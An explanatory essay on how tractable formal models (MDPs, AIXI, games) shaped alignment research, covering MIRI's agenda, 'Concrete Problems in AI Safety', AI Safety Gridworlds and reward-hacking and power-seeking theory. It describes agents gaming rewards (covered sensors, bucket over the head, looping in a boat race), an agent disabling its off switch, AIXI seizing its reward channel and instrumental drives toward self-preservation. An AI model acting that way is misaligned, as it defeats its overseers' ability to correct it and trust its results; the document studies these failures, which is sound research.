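# How the choice of tractable formal models shaped which AI risks researchers could see

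## What are the formal models, and what makes them tractable?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, alignment researchers reasoned about machines that nobody had built, using formal models from neighbouring subjects: Markov decision processes from operations research and reinforcement learning, expected utility and two-player games from economics, and an idealized agent, AIXI, from theoretical computer science. A formal model, or formalism, is a mathematical description of a situation, with stated parts and rules, that people can prove theorems about.

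All of these models are tractable to some degree, meaning they are simple enough for researchers to write down definitions and then prove or compute results with the tools they have. Some critics argue that this convenience steered attention: researchers stated precisely and proved theorems about the dangers that fit the models, but gave too little attention to those that fit badly. This is one hypothesis among several, and testing it requires some knowledge of what the models contain.

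### A cleaning robot as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on the subject, illustrate it with a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans in an office. Give the robot a mop, and some invented numbers, and its MDP has five parts:

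- States: the battery is high or low.
- Actions: on a high battery the robot cleans; on a low battery it can clean or recharge.
- Transition probabilities: cleaning on a high battery leaves it high half the time and low half the time. Cleaning on a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3 the battery dies, and someone has to carry the robot to its dock and charge it. Recharging always restores a high battery.
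- A reward function: 2 for a period of cleaning, 0 for recharging, −3 for a dead battery.
- A discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1: here 0.9.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows the subject as far as today's foundation models, still defines the single-agent problem by the same five-part list.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the battery is low, for example, how it got that way doesn't affect what happens next.

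The quantity to maximize is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.77. Discounting can represent impatience, but it also makes long-run totals easier to compare. A robot that earns 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 10. Without discounting, its total would be infinite and hard to compare with another infinite total. Sutton and Barto describe the discounted version as a little more complex conceptually but "much simpler mathematically".

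A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The cleaning robot has two policies that involve no randomness: always clean, or clean when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and every finite MDP has at least one.

### Working backwards

Suppose the robot has a single period left before someone scraps it. A high battery is then worth 2. On a low battery, cleaning has an expected reward of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 and recharging earns nothing, so it should clean. Now step back to two periods before the end. Recharging on a low battery leads to a high one, whose value the last step has already supplied, so it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Cleaning is worth 0.5 now plus the discounted average of what may follow, which comes to about 1.36. The best action has switched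 to recharging. Each further step back needs only the two numbers from the step before, and over a long life the values settle at about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one, with recharging still the better choice. (Set γ to zero and the robot cleans on a low battery every time, dead batteries or no.)

The general rule behind this arithmetic is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_*(s')]$$

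The value of a state is the value of its best action, and an action's value is the expected sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.

Over twenty periods the battery can follow about a million different sequences of high and low, but the backward calculation computes only forty numbers. The Markov property makes this possible. Once the current state is known, the past makes no difference to what follows, so each period needs only one number per state to sum up the future. If each flat battery caused lasting wear, two robots on "low" with different amounts of wear would face different futures, and the table would need a row for every degree of wear. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the property as a requirement on the state, which has to record whatever in the past matters for the future.

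The model is also easy to work with because a single number ranks every outcome. The equation takes a maximum, which requires an ordering. If the robot kept separate scores for clean floors, unbroken vases and undisturbed sleepers, with no rule for weighing one against another, many situations would have no best action.

In the online discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, an alignment researcher who had studied why different goals lead to similar means agreed that MDPs are unrealistic but called them "easier to prove things in". The researcher thought that starting with more complex environments would have meant spending far more time on the theorems for little gain.

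### Expected utility, games and AIXI

Expected utility is the older and more general idea. An agent has a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

Suppose the short way to a dirty room runs past a vase. Taking it gives a 90% chance of a quick job, worth 10, and a 10% chance of a broken vase, worth −50, so its expected utility is 4. The long way is always worth 6, so an expected utility maximizer takes the long way. An optimal policy in an MDP also maximizes expected utility, where the outcomes are whole futures and the utility of each future is its discounted sum of rewards.

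A two-player game adds a second decision-maker. Each player has a set of actions, and each pair of actions gives a payoff to each player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly random, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two firms' robots share a corridor. When a robot mops it, 3 units are subtracted from its own firm's payoff and 2 are added to each firm's payoff. Each firm does better if its robot doesn't mop, whatever the other robot does. In the only equilibrium, neither robot mops and each firm gets zero, although each would get 1 if both robots mopped.

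Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined game theory with MDPs. He called the MDP view "solipsistic" because other agents can appear in it only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game gives a second agent its own actions. In the version Littman solved, one agent tries to raise the reward and the other to lower it, and the best policy may have to be random, since a predictable player is easy to beat. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recounts learning afterwards that game theorists had studied this model, under the name "stochastic games", since 1953, four years before MDPs appeared. The MDP he thought he was generalizing was a restriction of this older model.

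AIXI removes a different limit. The cleaning robot's MDP comes with its states and probabilities filled in, whereas AIXI starts in an unknown world. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simple version in one line. In more compact notation it comes to this:

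$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=t}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that could be generating the robot's world. Run on a universal computer *U* and given the robot's actions *a* from step 1 to step *m*, it outputs a percept *e* for each step, made up of an observation and a reward *r*. AIXI keeps every program that agrees with its experience so far and weights each by its length ℓ in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step *t* to the end of the robot's life at step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and choose the best action at each step until the end.

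No computer can carry this out, though a machine can approach the right answer in the limit. Hutter therefore describes AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". AIXI is tractable only in the sense that people can prove theorems about it. Once someone fixes *U*, the lifetime and the possible actions and perceptions, the formula determines what AIXI does. One theorem is that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but grants that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of modern AI.

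### What the convenience costs

In *On the Significance of Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton (1997) listed the main attractions of the MDP as its generality, its simplicity, and its emphasis on goal-directed interaction between an agent and its environment. He guessed that MDPs would remain attractive because many attempts to extend the framework end up fitting a wider class of problems into it.

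That guess has held up, but it is easier to fit a problem into the framework than to keep it solvable there. For example, a cleaning robot with a poor camera cannot tell which room it is in. Redefining its state as everything it has ever observed makes the problem an MDP again. But no complete history ever repeats, so a stored value is never reused and the backward calculation loses its advantage. Sutton and Barto acknowledge a tension "between breadth of applicability and mathematical tractability", which they find throughout AI.

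The usual way to ease the tension is to make assumptions. Five of them matter for AI risk.

1. A fixed boundary separates the agent from its world. For Sutton and Barto, whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. The robot's wheels, battery and camera are all outside, and only the choosing is inside. Damage or changes to the machinery that does the choosing have no natural place in this picture.
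2. The reward comes from outside. The same chapter puts the computation of reward beyond the agent's power to change at will, because the reward defines the task. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, finds the convention in most disciplines that study decisions, whether they call the number reward, utility, payoff or cost.
3. There is one agent, and it has one objective. Residents, cats and rival robots dissolve into the transition probabilities. Sutton's 2022 paper leaves other agents out of the common model on purpose, along with language and three-dimensional space, as too specific to our world. Games relax half of this assumption, since there are two players, but each still has a single payoff to maximize.
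4. The set of actions is known. If the modeller lists "clean" and "recharge", no policy will include jamming the off switch. If the actions are motor voltages, some sequence of them might jam it, and then everything depends on whether the states record that the switch no longer works.
5. The agent behaves optimally. Many theorems describe the best policy, which real systems seldom have. Solving the Bellman equation outright takes accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computing power and Markov states, three conditions that Sutton and Barto call rarely true in practice. Backgammon meets the first and the last, but it has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, and they reckoned that the calculation would take thousands of years.

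AIXI keeps most of these assumptions: the boundary between agent and environment, the externally supplied reward, and the agent's optimality. It drops the Markov assumption and prior knowledge of the environment.

### From assumption to habit

Assumptions do little harm while researchers remember making them, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), who work in reinforcement learning, argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that their field has stopped noticing some of its own. One dogma is a focus on environments. The field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but no standard model of an agent. Another is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. They write of both that "we tend not to question these aspects of our research programme". They find the origin understandable, since starting from Markov models gave researchers efficient, well-understood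 algorithms.

Their remaining dogma is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing a sum of rewards can capture any goal. They use the word "dogma" less firmly here because the hypothesis was at least stated openly. Citing earlier proofs, they point out that a standard reward function can represent preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One is completeness, which requires a ranking, or a tie, between any two outcomes. A designer who thinks a resident's privacy and a clean floor are not comparable cannot express that view as a reward. Another axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk, such as valuing certainty in ways that no utility function reproduces.

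*Three Dogmas* is a position paper about the science of agents rather than their dangers, and it does not count how often researchers made these assumptions without thinking. Later work gives more evidence that they did so out of habit. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) examines Atari video games, a standard test for algorithms defined on MDPs. A single screen is not a Markov state, because a still picture of a ball does not show which way it is moving. In practice, programmers give the agent several recent frames and repeat each action for several more. Castro varied those settings and the scores changed a great deal, so the theory matched the test less closely than the usual presentation implies.

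*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) offers a reason why such habits last. Researchers who want a finished optimal policy need a formalism that guarantees one, so they use MDPs. They then test on tasks with a clear optimal policy, which makes the original aim look natural. Because the aim, the formalism and the test tasks reinforce one another, it is hard to replace just one of them.

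### Three ways a model can hide a risk

None of this shows that researchers missed a danger. To judge whether they did, it helps to distinguish three things that can happen to a risk when researchers adopt a model.

A formal model may be unable to express something that matters for AI risk. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are all computable programs, but AIXI itself is not computable. Genewein and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot consider itself part of its environment. For example, a cleaning robot running AIXI could have no exact hypothesis in which its own processor was one of the objects in the building. Fixing this requires changing the mathematics, however careful the modeller is, and their report describes a 2025 extension of the theory intended to do so.

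The model may also rule out the risk by assumption. Suppose the robot finds that it can cover its dirt sensor and collect the reward for a spotless floor. An MDP can include a state called "sensor covered" with a high reward. But the reward defines the task, so a robot that covers its sensor counts as performing well. To call this a failure, we need a separate standard based on what the owner wanted, and the five parts of the MDP do not include one.

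Researchers can also miss a risk when their model can express it but they don't study it. Littman's retrospective gives an example. In 1994 he was interested in general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, as they do for the two robots in the corridor. His framework could describe these games, but he could not work out anything concrete before the deadline, so the paper dealt only with pure conflict. He returned to general-sum games in several later papers, and still doubts that the general case has a meaningful solution.

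The right description can depend on whether one is judging a whole family of models or one particular model. Some MDPs can represent a robot that jams its off switch, but the two-state battery model cannot, and a researcher who worked only with models like it might never have thought to ask about that possibility.

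## Why did early alignment researchers choose these models?

Hutter developed AIXI as a theory of intelligence, not to study danger. Decision theory already described how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction described how to make predictions when it doesn't. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined the two. Hutter later called the result a mathematical "solution" (his quotation marks) of the AI problem.

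People who worried about AI found another use for AIXI, because its formula settles what the agent does. Earlier warnings described powerful machines only in words, so a sceptic could always reply that a sensible designer would build the machine differently. That reply was not available with AIXI. If the agent can take control of the channel that delivers its rewards and send itself the highest one, the formula favours doing so. Alignment researchers later described AIXI as a watershed because it was the first complete specification of an extremely capable agent, and therefore the first whose misalignment they could state exactly.

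The framework was also convenient to build on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists versions in which agents modify themselves, tamper with their own observations, make copies of themselves or share a world with other agents. Theorists could study one of these problems without first inventing a new agent.

### What MIRI was looking for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was open about how it chose problems. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) proposed six research topics and explained the choice in a section headed "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused".

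By "tractable" they meant that a topic contained concrete open problems people could make progress on immediately. They granted that aligning a real smarter-than-human system would take much other work, but thought that work would be difficult or impossible to begin without a design to look at. By "uncrowded" they meant that not many people already studied the topic, so they left out program verification (proving that software meets its specification) even though they considered it crucial. By "focused" they meant useful specifically for making AI aligned rather than more capable. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to a future AI.

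Soares and Fallenstein's own account shows that tractability affected how much attention their agenda gave each of three challenges. These were building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying good goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. They wrote that the first challenge produced the most tractable questions, and four of their six topics belong to it.

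Despite this filter, MIRI's researchers still questioned the standard assumptions, and they were interested in AIXI largely because of what was missing from it. Their four topics include cases that AIXI and its relatives handle badly, such as an agent that is part of the world it is trying to model, a reasoner that cannot work out every consequence of its beliefs, and an agent that has to trust a successor smarter than itself. They also warned that an agent with a near-perfect score on an AIXI-style measure of intelligence would probably seize its observation channel rather than do what the reward was supposed to encourage.

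Under the heading "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", the researchers answered that anyone who works in advance runs this risk, and that starting early was wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute, even if some effort was wasted. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks it is too early to start, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the researchers should have started on something else. In a revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they moved the selection criteria to the front and dropped the heading about irrelevance.

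The researchers' skills also help explain the choice. In an essay titled *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI, which had three researchers at the time, explained that it selected them for their skill in mathematics and computer science rather than in forecasting or politics. It described competition between developers, who might cut corners to get ahead, as an important problem that it did not work on.

### Unlimited computing power first

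MIRI generated its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". One way to simplify a challenge is to assume unlimited computing power, an approach researchers call unbounded analysis. Their favourite argument for it comes from chess.

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends, as the drawing rules ensure it will. It then marks the final positions as wins, draws or losses and works backwards, choosing the best move for whoever's turn it is. The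 same kind of backward calculation solved the cleaning robot's MDP.

No real computer can search the whole tree, so Shannon also considered shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion in a match. MIRI argued that someone with Poe's understanding could not even have started on the practical program, because without the idea of a search tree he could not have known what the shortcuts should approximate.

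MIRI thought that alignment was still at Poe's stage, and illustrated this with an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, brute force would work, since the computer could run a limited version of AIXI. If the box were breakable, the best plan would probably be to open it and alter the score. To make diamond, though, the computer would have to look inside each program it was using as a hypothesis about the world and find the carbon atoms, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that program for a computer of any size.

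Defenders of unbounded analysis preferred it to experiments with small working systems. They said the algorithms of the time could not display some of the behaviour they worried about, such as an agent reasoning freely about whether to rewrite itself. They also thought precise idealizations made arguments easier to settle, since everyone could check what followed from the definitions.

They also listed the method's pitfalls. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a computer would expose may go unnoticed. A researcher may also simplify away the thing that was confusing. Suppose the puzzle is how an agent could come to trust a smarter successor. Letting the agent simulate its successor exactly removes the puzzle, but only by assuming that the agent is bigger than its successor. One warning sign they gave was a paper that was too easy to write. A theorist can also hide the difficulty in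 a symbol, for example by adding a term to the agent's formula for "the value of whatever my actions do to my own hardware" and never explaining how to compute it.

This list is evidence against the view that convenience blinded these researchers, although people can know about a mistake and still make it.

### Would real systems look anything like AIXI?

Critics at the time doubted this choice of models. In an online exchange with a researcher who worked for MIRI, one critic said that work on AIXI-like constructions was probably a waste of time. The critic expected real general AI to be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques, as the human mind seems to be, so a safety proof for an idealized agent might not apply to it. In the critic's view, AIXI had shown only that the ideal theory is simple and that all the difficulty lies in practice. The critic also expected general AI within 10 to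 15 years and thought a theory-first programme would be useless until it was nearly complete. The critic thought it would be better to start with something like the recommendation systems that were showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics.

The researcher agreed that safety work should draw on practical algorithms and welcomed small-scale projects like those the critic described. But the researcher argued that a theorist could design a safe agent around an ideal predictor and ask later whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it, just as programmers often rely on what a component does without knowing how it works. The researcher also worried that methods that work on weak systems might fail on a superintelligent one, which could face decisions unlike any in its training data. Another participant argued that AIXI could be instructive even if no real system resembled it, because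 advanced AI, like AIXI, will have to explore and learn about an unfamiliar world and may be able to interfere with its own rewards.

Much of this disagreement is about what the idealized theory is for. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates several justifications that the theory's defenders had sometimes treated as one. One is that a precise theory would let people build an aligned AI from the ground up. Daniel Dewey of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy objected in 2017 that AIXI and Solomonoff's theory, which are very close to what MIRI was attempting, did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suspected that good reasoning is inherently messy, in which case there may be no precise theory to find.

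A more modest justification is that the research makes people less confused. Soares argued roughly this in 2017, writing that he expected the research to help with many failure modes at once, plausibly including unknown ones. Dewey's objection is weaker against this justification, because people can learn from a theory without implementing it. But it is much harder to tell whether research with this aim is working.

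Others questioned whether advanced AI would be an agent at all. Everitt and colleagues report that Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, believed specialized tools could automate AI research and together become superhuman, without any component that plans towards a goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen replied that people would have strong incentives to make such tools more general, since an AI can help more when it handles more tasks. By 2018, the choice of model was an open question even among researchers who used it. Everitt and colleagues, who included Hutter, called finding the right conceptual models "a major challenge" for the field.

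### The model that came with the textbook

Many early alignment researchers never had to choose these models, because they had learned to think in terms of them as AI students, before they thought about risk. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, describes a consensus that had formed around the rational agent, which perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve its objectives as fully as possible. Probability theory deals with the agent's uncertainty, and utility theory defines its objectives. Control theory, economics, operations research and statistics use similar concepts, which gave AI strong connections to those fields.

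Russell calls this approach the standard model. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he defines it as designing systems to optimize a fixed, known objective, and says AI has worked this way since its inception. Designers can state the objective completely for a simulated chessboard, but in the real world, he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, they have very little chance of doing so, and a sufficiently capable machine that pursues the wrong objective may escape human control. This warning itself relies on the standard model, because it assumes that the machine optimizes whatever objective it has. If trained systems turn out not to do that, the danger will look different.

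Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about the true objective, an idea he and his colleagues developed as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game still assumes that there is an objective to maximize, even though the machine no longer knows what it is.

### Talking to machine learning researchers

Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, watched all four symposia on AI that the White House held in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalls how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Safety researchers who wanted this audience to listen to them had a good reason to avoid discussing superintelligence.

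That June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had tried to provide an alternative. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and thought that extreme scenarios led to speculative discussions that lacked precision. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement of the paper, said that concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. The paper defines an accident as a case where designers had some objective in mind and the system they built for it did something harmful and unexpected. It describes five problems, with an office cleaning robot as the running example:

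- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot can't ask about every stray object, but should still throw away candy wrappers and keep cellphones.
- Safe exploration: the robot may try out mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
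- Distributional shift: the robot learned on factory floors to use harsh cleaning materials, which do a lot of harm in an office.

Amodei and colleagues said they would discuss reinforcement learning agents and supervised systems, which learn from labelled examples, "for concreteness", though they knew other kinds of AI were possible. They expected reinforcement learning and greater autonomy to make accidents more likely, and thought systems that only make recommendations had fairly limited potential for harm.

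Modeling AI with Markov decision processes (MDPs) was sensible given the evidence in 2016. The systems that impressed people most were AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players that year, and agents that played Atari games. In 2017, AlphaZero mastered several board games with one method. All of these systems learned by reinforcement, in worlds with clear rules and a score. Language models were a minor concern. Amodei and colleagues mention one as a system that might output offensive text without recognizing the problem. Researchers may have used MDPs because they were easy to prove things about, or because they fitted the best AI of the day. Documents from the time support both explanations.

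Amodei and colleagues also question the formalism they borrow. They point out that some physical device has to compute the reward, and that an agent with enough freedom could tamper with the device or coerce a human who supplies the reward. They add that when an agent sees only part of its world, there is always a reward function of its actions and observations that matches the true objective, but it is often far too complicated to use.

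*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves out some risks mostly because of how it defines an accident. If someone uses an AI to attack people and it works as planned, that is not an accident, because nothing unexpected has happened. Amodei and colleagues list abuse, security, fairness, privacy and policy as separate subjects and strongly support work on them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original paper's five problems with real cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

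### Safety on a ten-by-ten grid

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind turned safety problems into small tests that anyone could run. The test worlds are Markov decision processes (MDPs), except for one in which the agent can't observe the full state. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. It loses a point per step and, in several of the worlds, gains 50 for reaching a goal.

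"AI Safety Gridworlds" added a second scoring rule, the performance function, to the usual parts of a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent never sees this function, which measures what the designers really wanted. We need this separate standard to say that a robot with a covered dirt sensor has failed. In one gridworld, for example, the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes them all look watered. The performance function counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

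Leike and colleagues trained two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. In four of the worlds, both earned high reward but did badly on the hidden measure. For instance, they wore the bucket, and in a boat race they went back and forth over one rewarding tile instead of going round the track. In a world with an off switch, A2C learned to disable it while Rainbow ignored it, as earlier theory had predicted. Leike and colleagues expected the failures, since neither algorithm could discover the hidden measure. The experiment is little evidence of how common such failures are, but it gave researchers an easy way to reproduce them.

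"AI Safety Gridworlds" used grids because simple worlds make learning easy and leave fewer other explanations for a result. An algorithm that is unsafe on a grid is also unlikely to be safe in a harder setting, though the paper stressed that passing the tests would not prove an algorithm safe. It left out interpretability, problems with several agents, formal verification, scalable oversight and reward learning because it was "more difficult to specify them as gridworld environments", not because the researchers considered them unimportant. Among the documents of this period, this is the most direct example of a formalism determining which safety problems researchers would study.

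"AI Safety Gridworlds" made some effort to push against the limits of the Markov decision process (MDP). It noted that the usual boundary between agent and environment does not hold for a program running on a real computer, so it included a world containing a flask of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns the agent 5 points but makes it move at random most of the time, and the standard version of Rainbow drank it. This puts a little self-modification into an MDP, but only by letting the world change one number inside the agent.

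The grids have outlasted the algorithms first tested on them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and tested four language models on them. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden measure. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

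These results are harder to interpret than the original ones because the prompts did not explain the goal, the rewards or the safety rules. Telling another Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so confusion accounts for part of the problem. In another world, crossing a certain tile carries a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes this penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. GPT-5-mini's visible reward was 28.1 and its hidden score was 13.4. The gap is about half of 30, which is what we'd expect from a model that crosses the tile in nearly every episode, whether or not the supervisor is there. A2C and Rainbow had learned to cross it when the supervisor was away, but GPT-5-mini may not have known that the tile was bad. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score in the off-switch world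 because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

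## Which dangers did Markov decision processes bring into view?

Mathematically, each of the 2017 gridworlds was a single MDP with two reward functions, one visible and one hidden. Once researchers wrote the problem this way, they could prove when an agent gains on one reward function while losing on the other. MDPs also let them ask what an optimal policy tends to do when nobody knows which reward function it is optimal for.

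### When is a proxy safe to pursue?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start with a true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the system actually optimizes. Each policy π has a value *J* under each of them, meaning its expected discounted return. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

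$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The definition assumes only that training moves from policy to policy and tends towards higher proxy reward, not that it finds the best policy.

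In their example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but each extra point of proxy reward comes from cleaning another room, which at least makes up for the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' importance can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above a clean kitchen alone.

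These conclusions assume that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. They can change if it acts at random, as the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom shows when every room is truly worth 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward. The two measures rank the robots in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable after all.

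Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP where the agent may use any stochastic policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. This holds whatever the transition probabilities are.

The proof works because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If we plot policies by their visit counts, policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel sheets. Unless the proxy's sheets are parallel to the true reward's, some small change to the policy raises its value under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

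Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when an agent chooses from a finite list of policies, even if the list contains every deterministic policy. The result needs one small extra condition, supplied by later authors, that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line. But the impossibility still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

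Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", since it treats a tiny loss like a huge one. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, will not solve climate change in the process. The researchers add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and in 2022 they thought developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. The theorem does rule out writing a reward for a narrow task and being certain that pursuing it will never conflict with broader human values. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

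The transition probabilities in an MDP can be wrong, as well as the rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same test to agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Such a model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second does better in the real world. The proof about rewards does not carry over, because value is not linear in the transition probabilities, but a different proof establishes the same impossibility for large sets of policies. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies helps less than it does with rewards, because the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward do not guarantee a useful unexploitable model. More encouragingly, the paper shows that there is a safe horizon, which is how far ahead the agent can plan without its errors exceeding a size the designers have chosen to tolerate.

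### The same means for different ends

Researchers had described the other danger that MDPs made exact before it was put into mathematics. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, and in 2012 Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, summarizes their shared view that even if we know nothing about what an agent ultimately wants, we should expect it to want to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom also expected it to want better technology.

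An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π can calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. Bostrom combined this argument with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. We therefore can't rely on an intelligent machine to abandon π for a more worthwhile goal.

These arguments were informal, and they had exceptions. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that benefits from changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, since others will then be more willing to deal with it. Some sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also suspected that people were projecting human ambition onto machines. That suspicion would be harder to maintain if the tendency could be derived from an MDP, which contains no human psychology.

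### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, attempted the derivation, and published the final version at a major machine learning conference in 2021. They used optimal policies to stand for highly intelligent agents, and defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In an MDP, the power of a state *s* is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

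Here V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the return of the best policy from *s* when the reward function is *R* and the discount factor is γ, and 𝔼 is the average over many possible reward functions. A state is powerful if an agent could do well from there under most of them. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front converts the total into roughly an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

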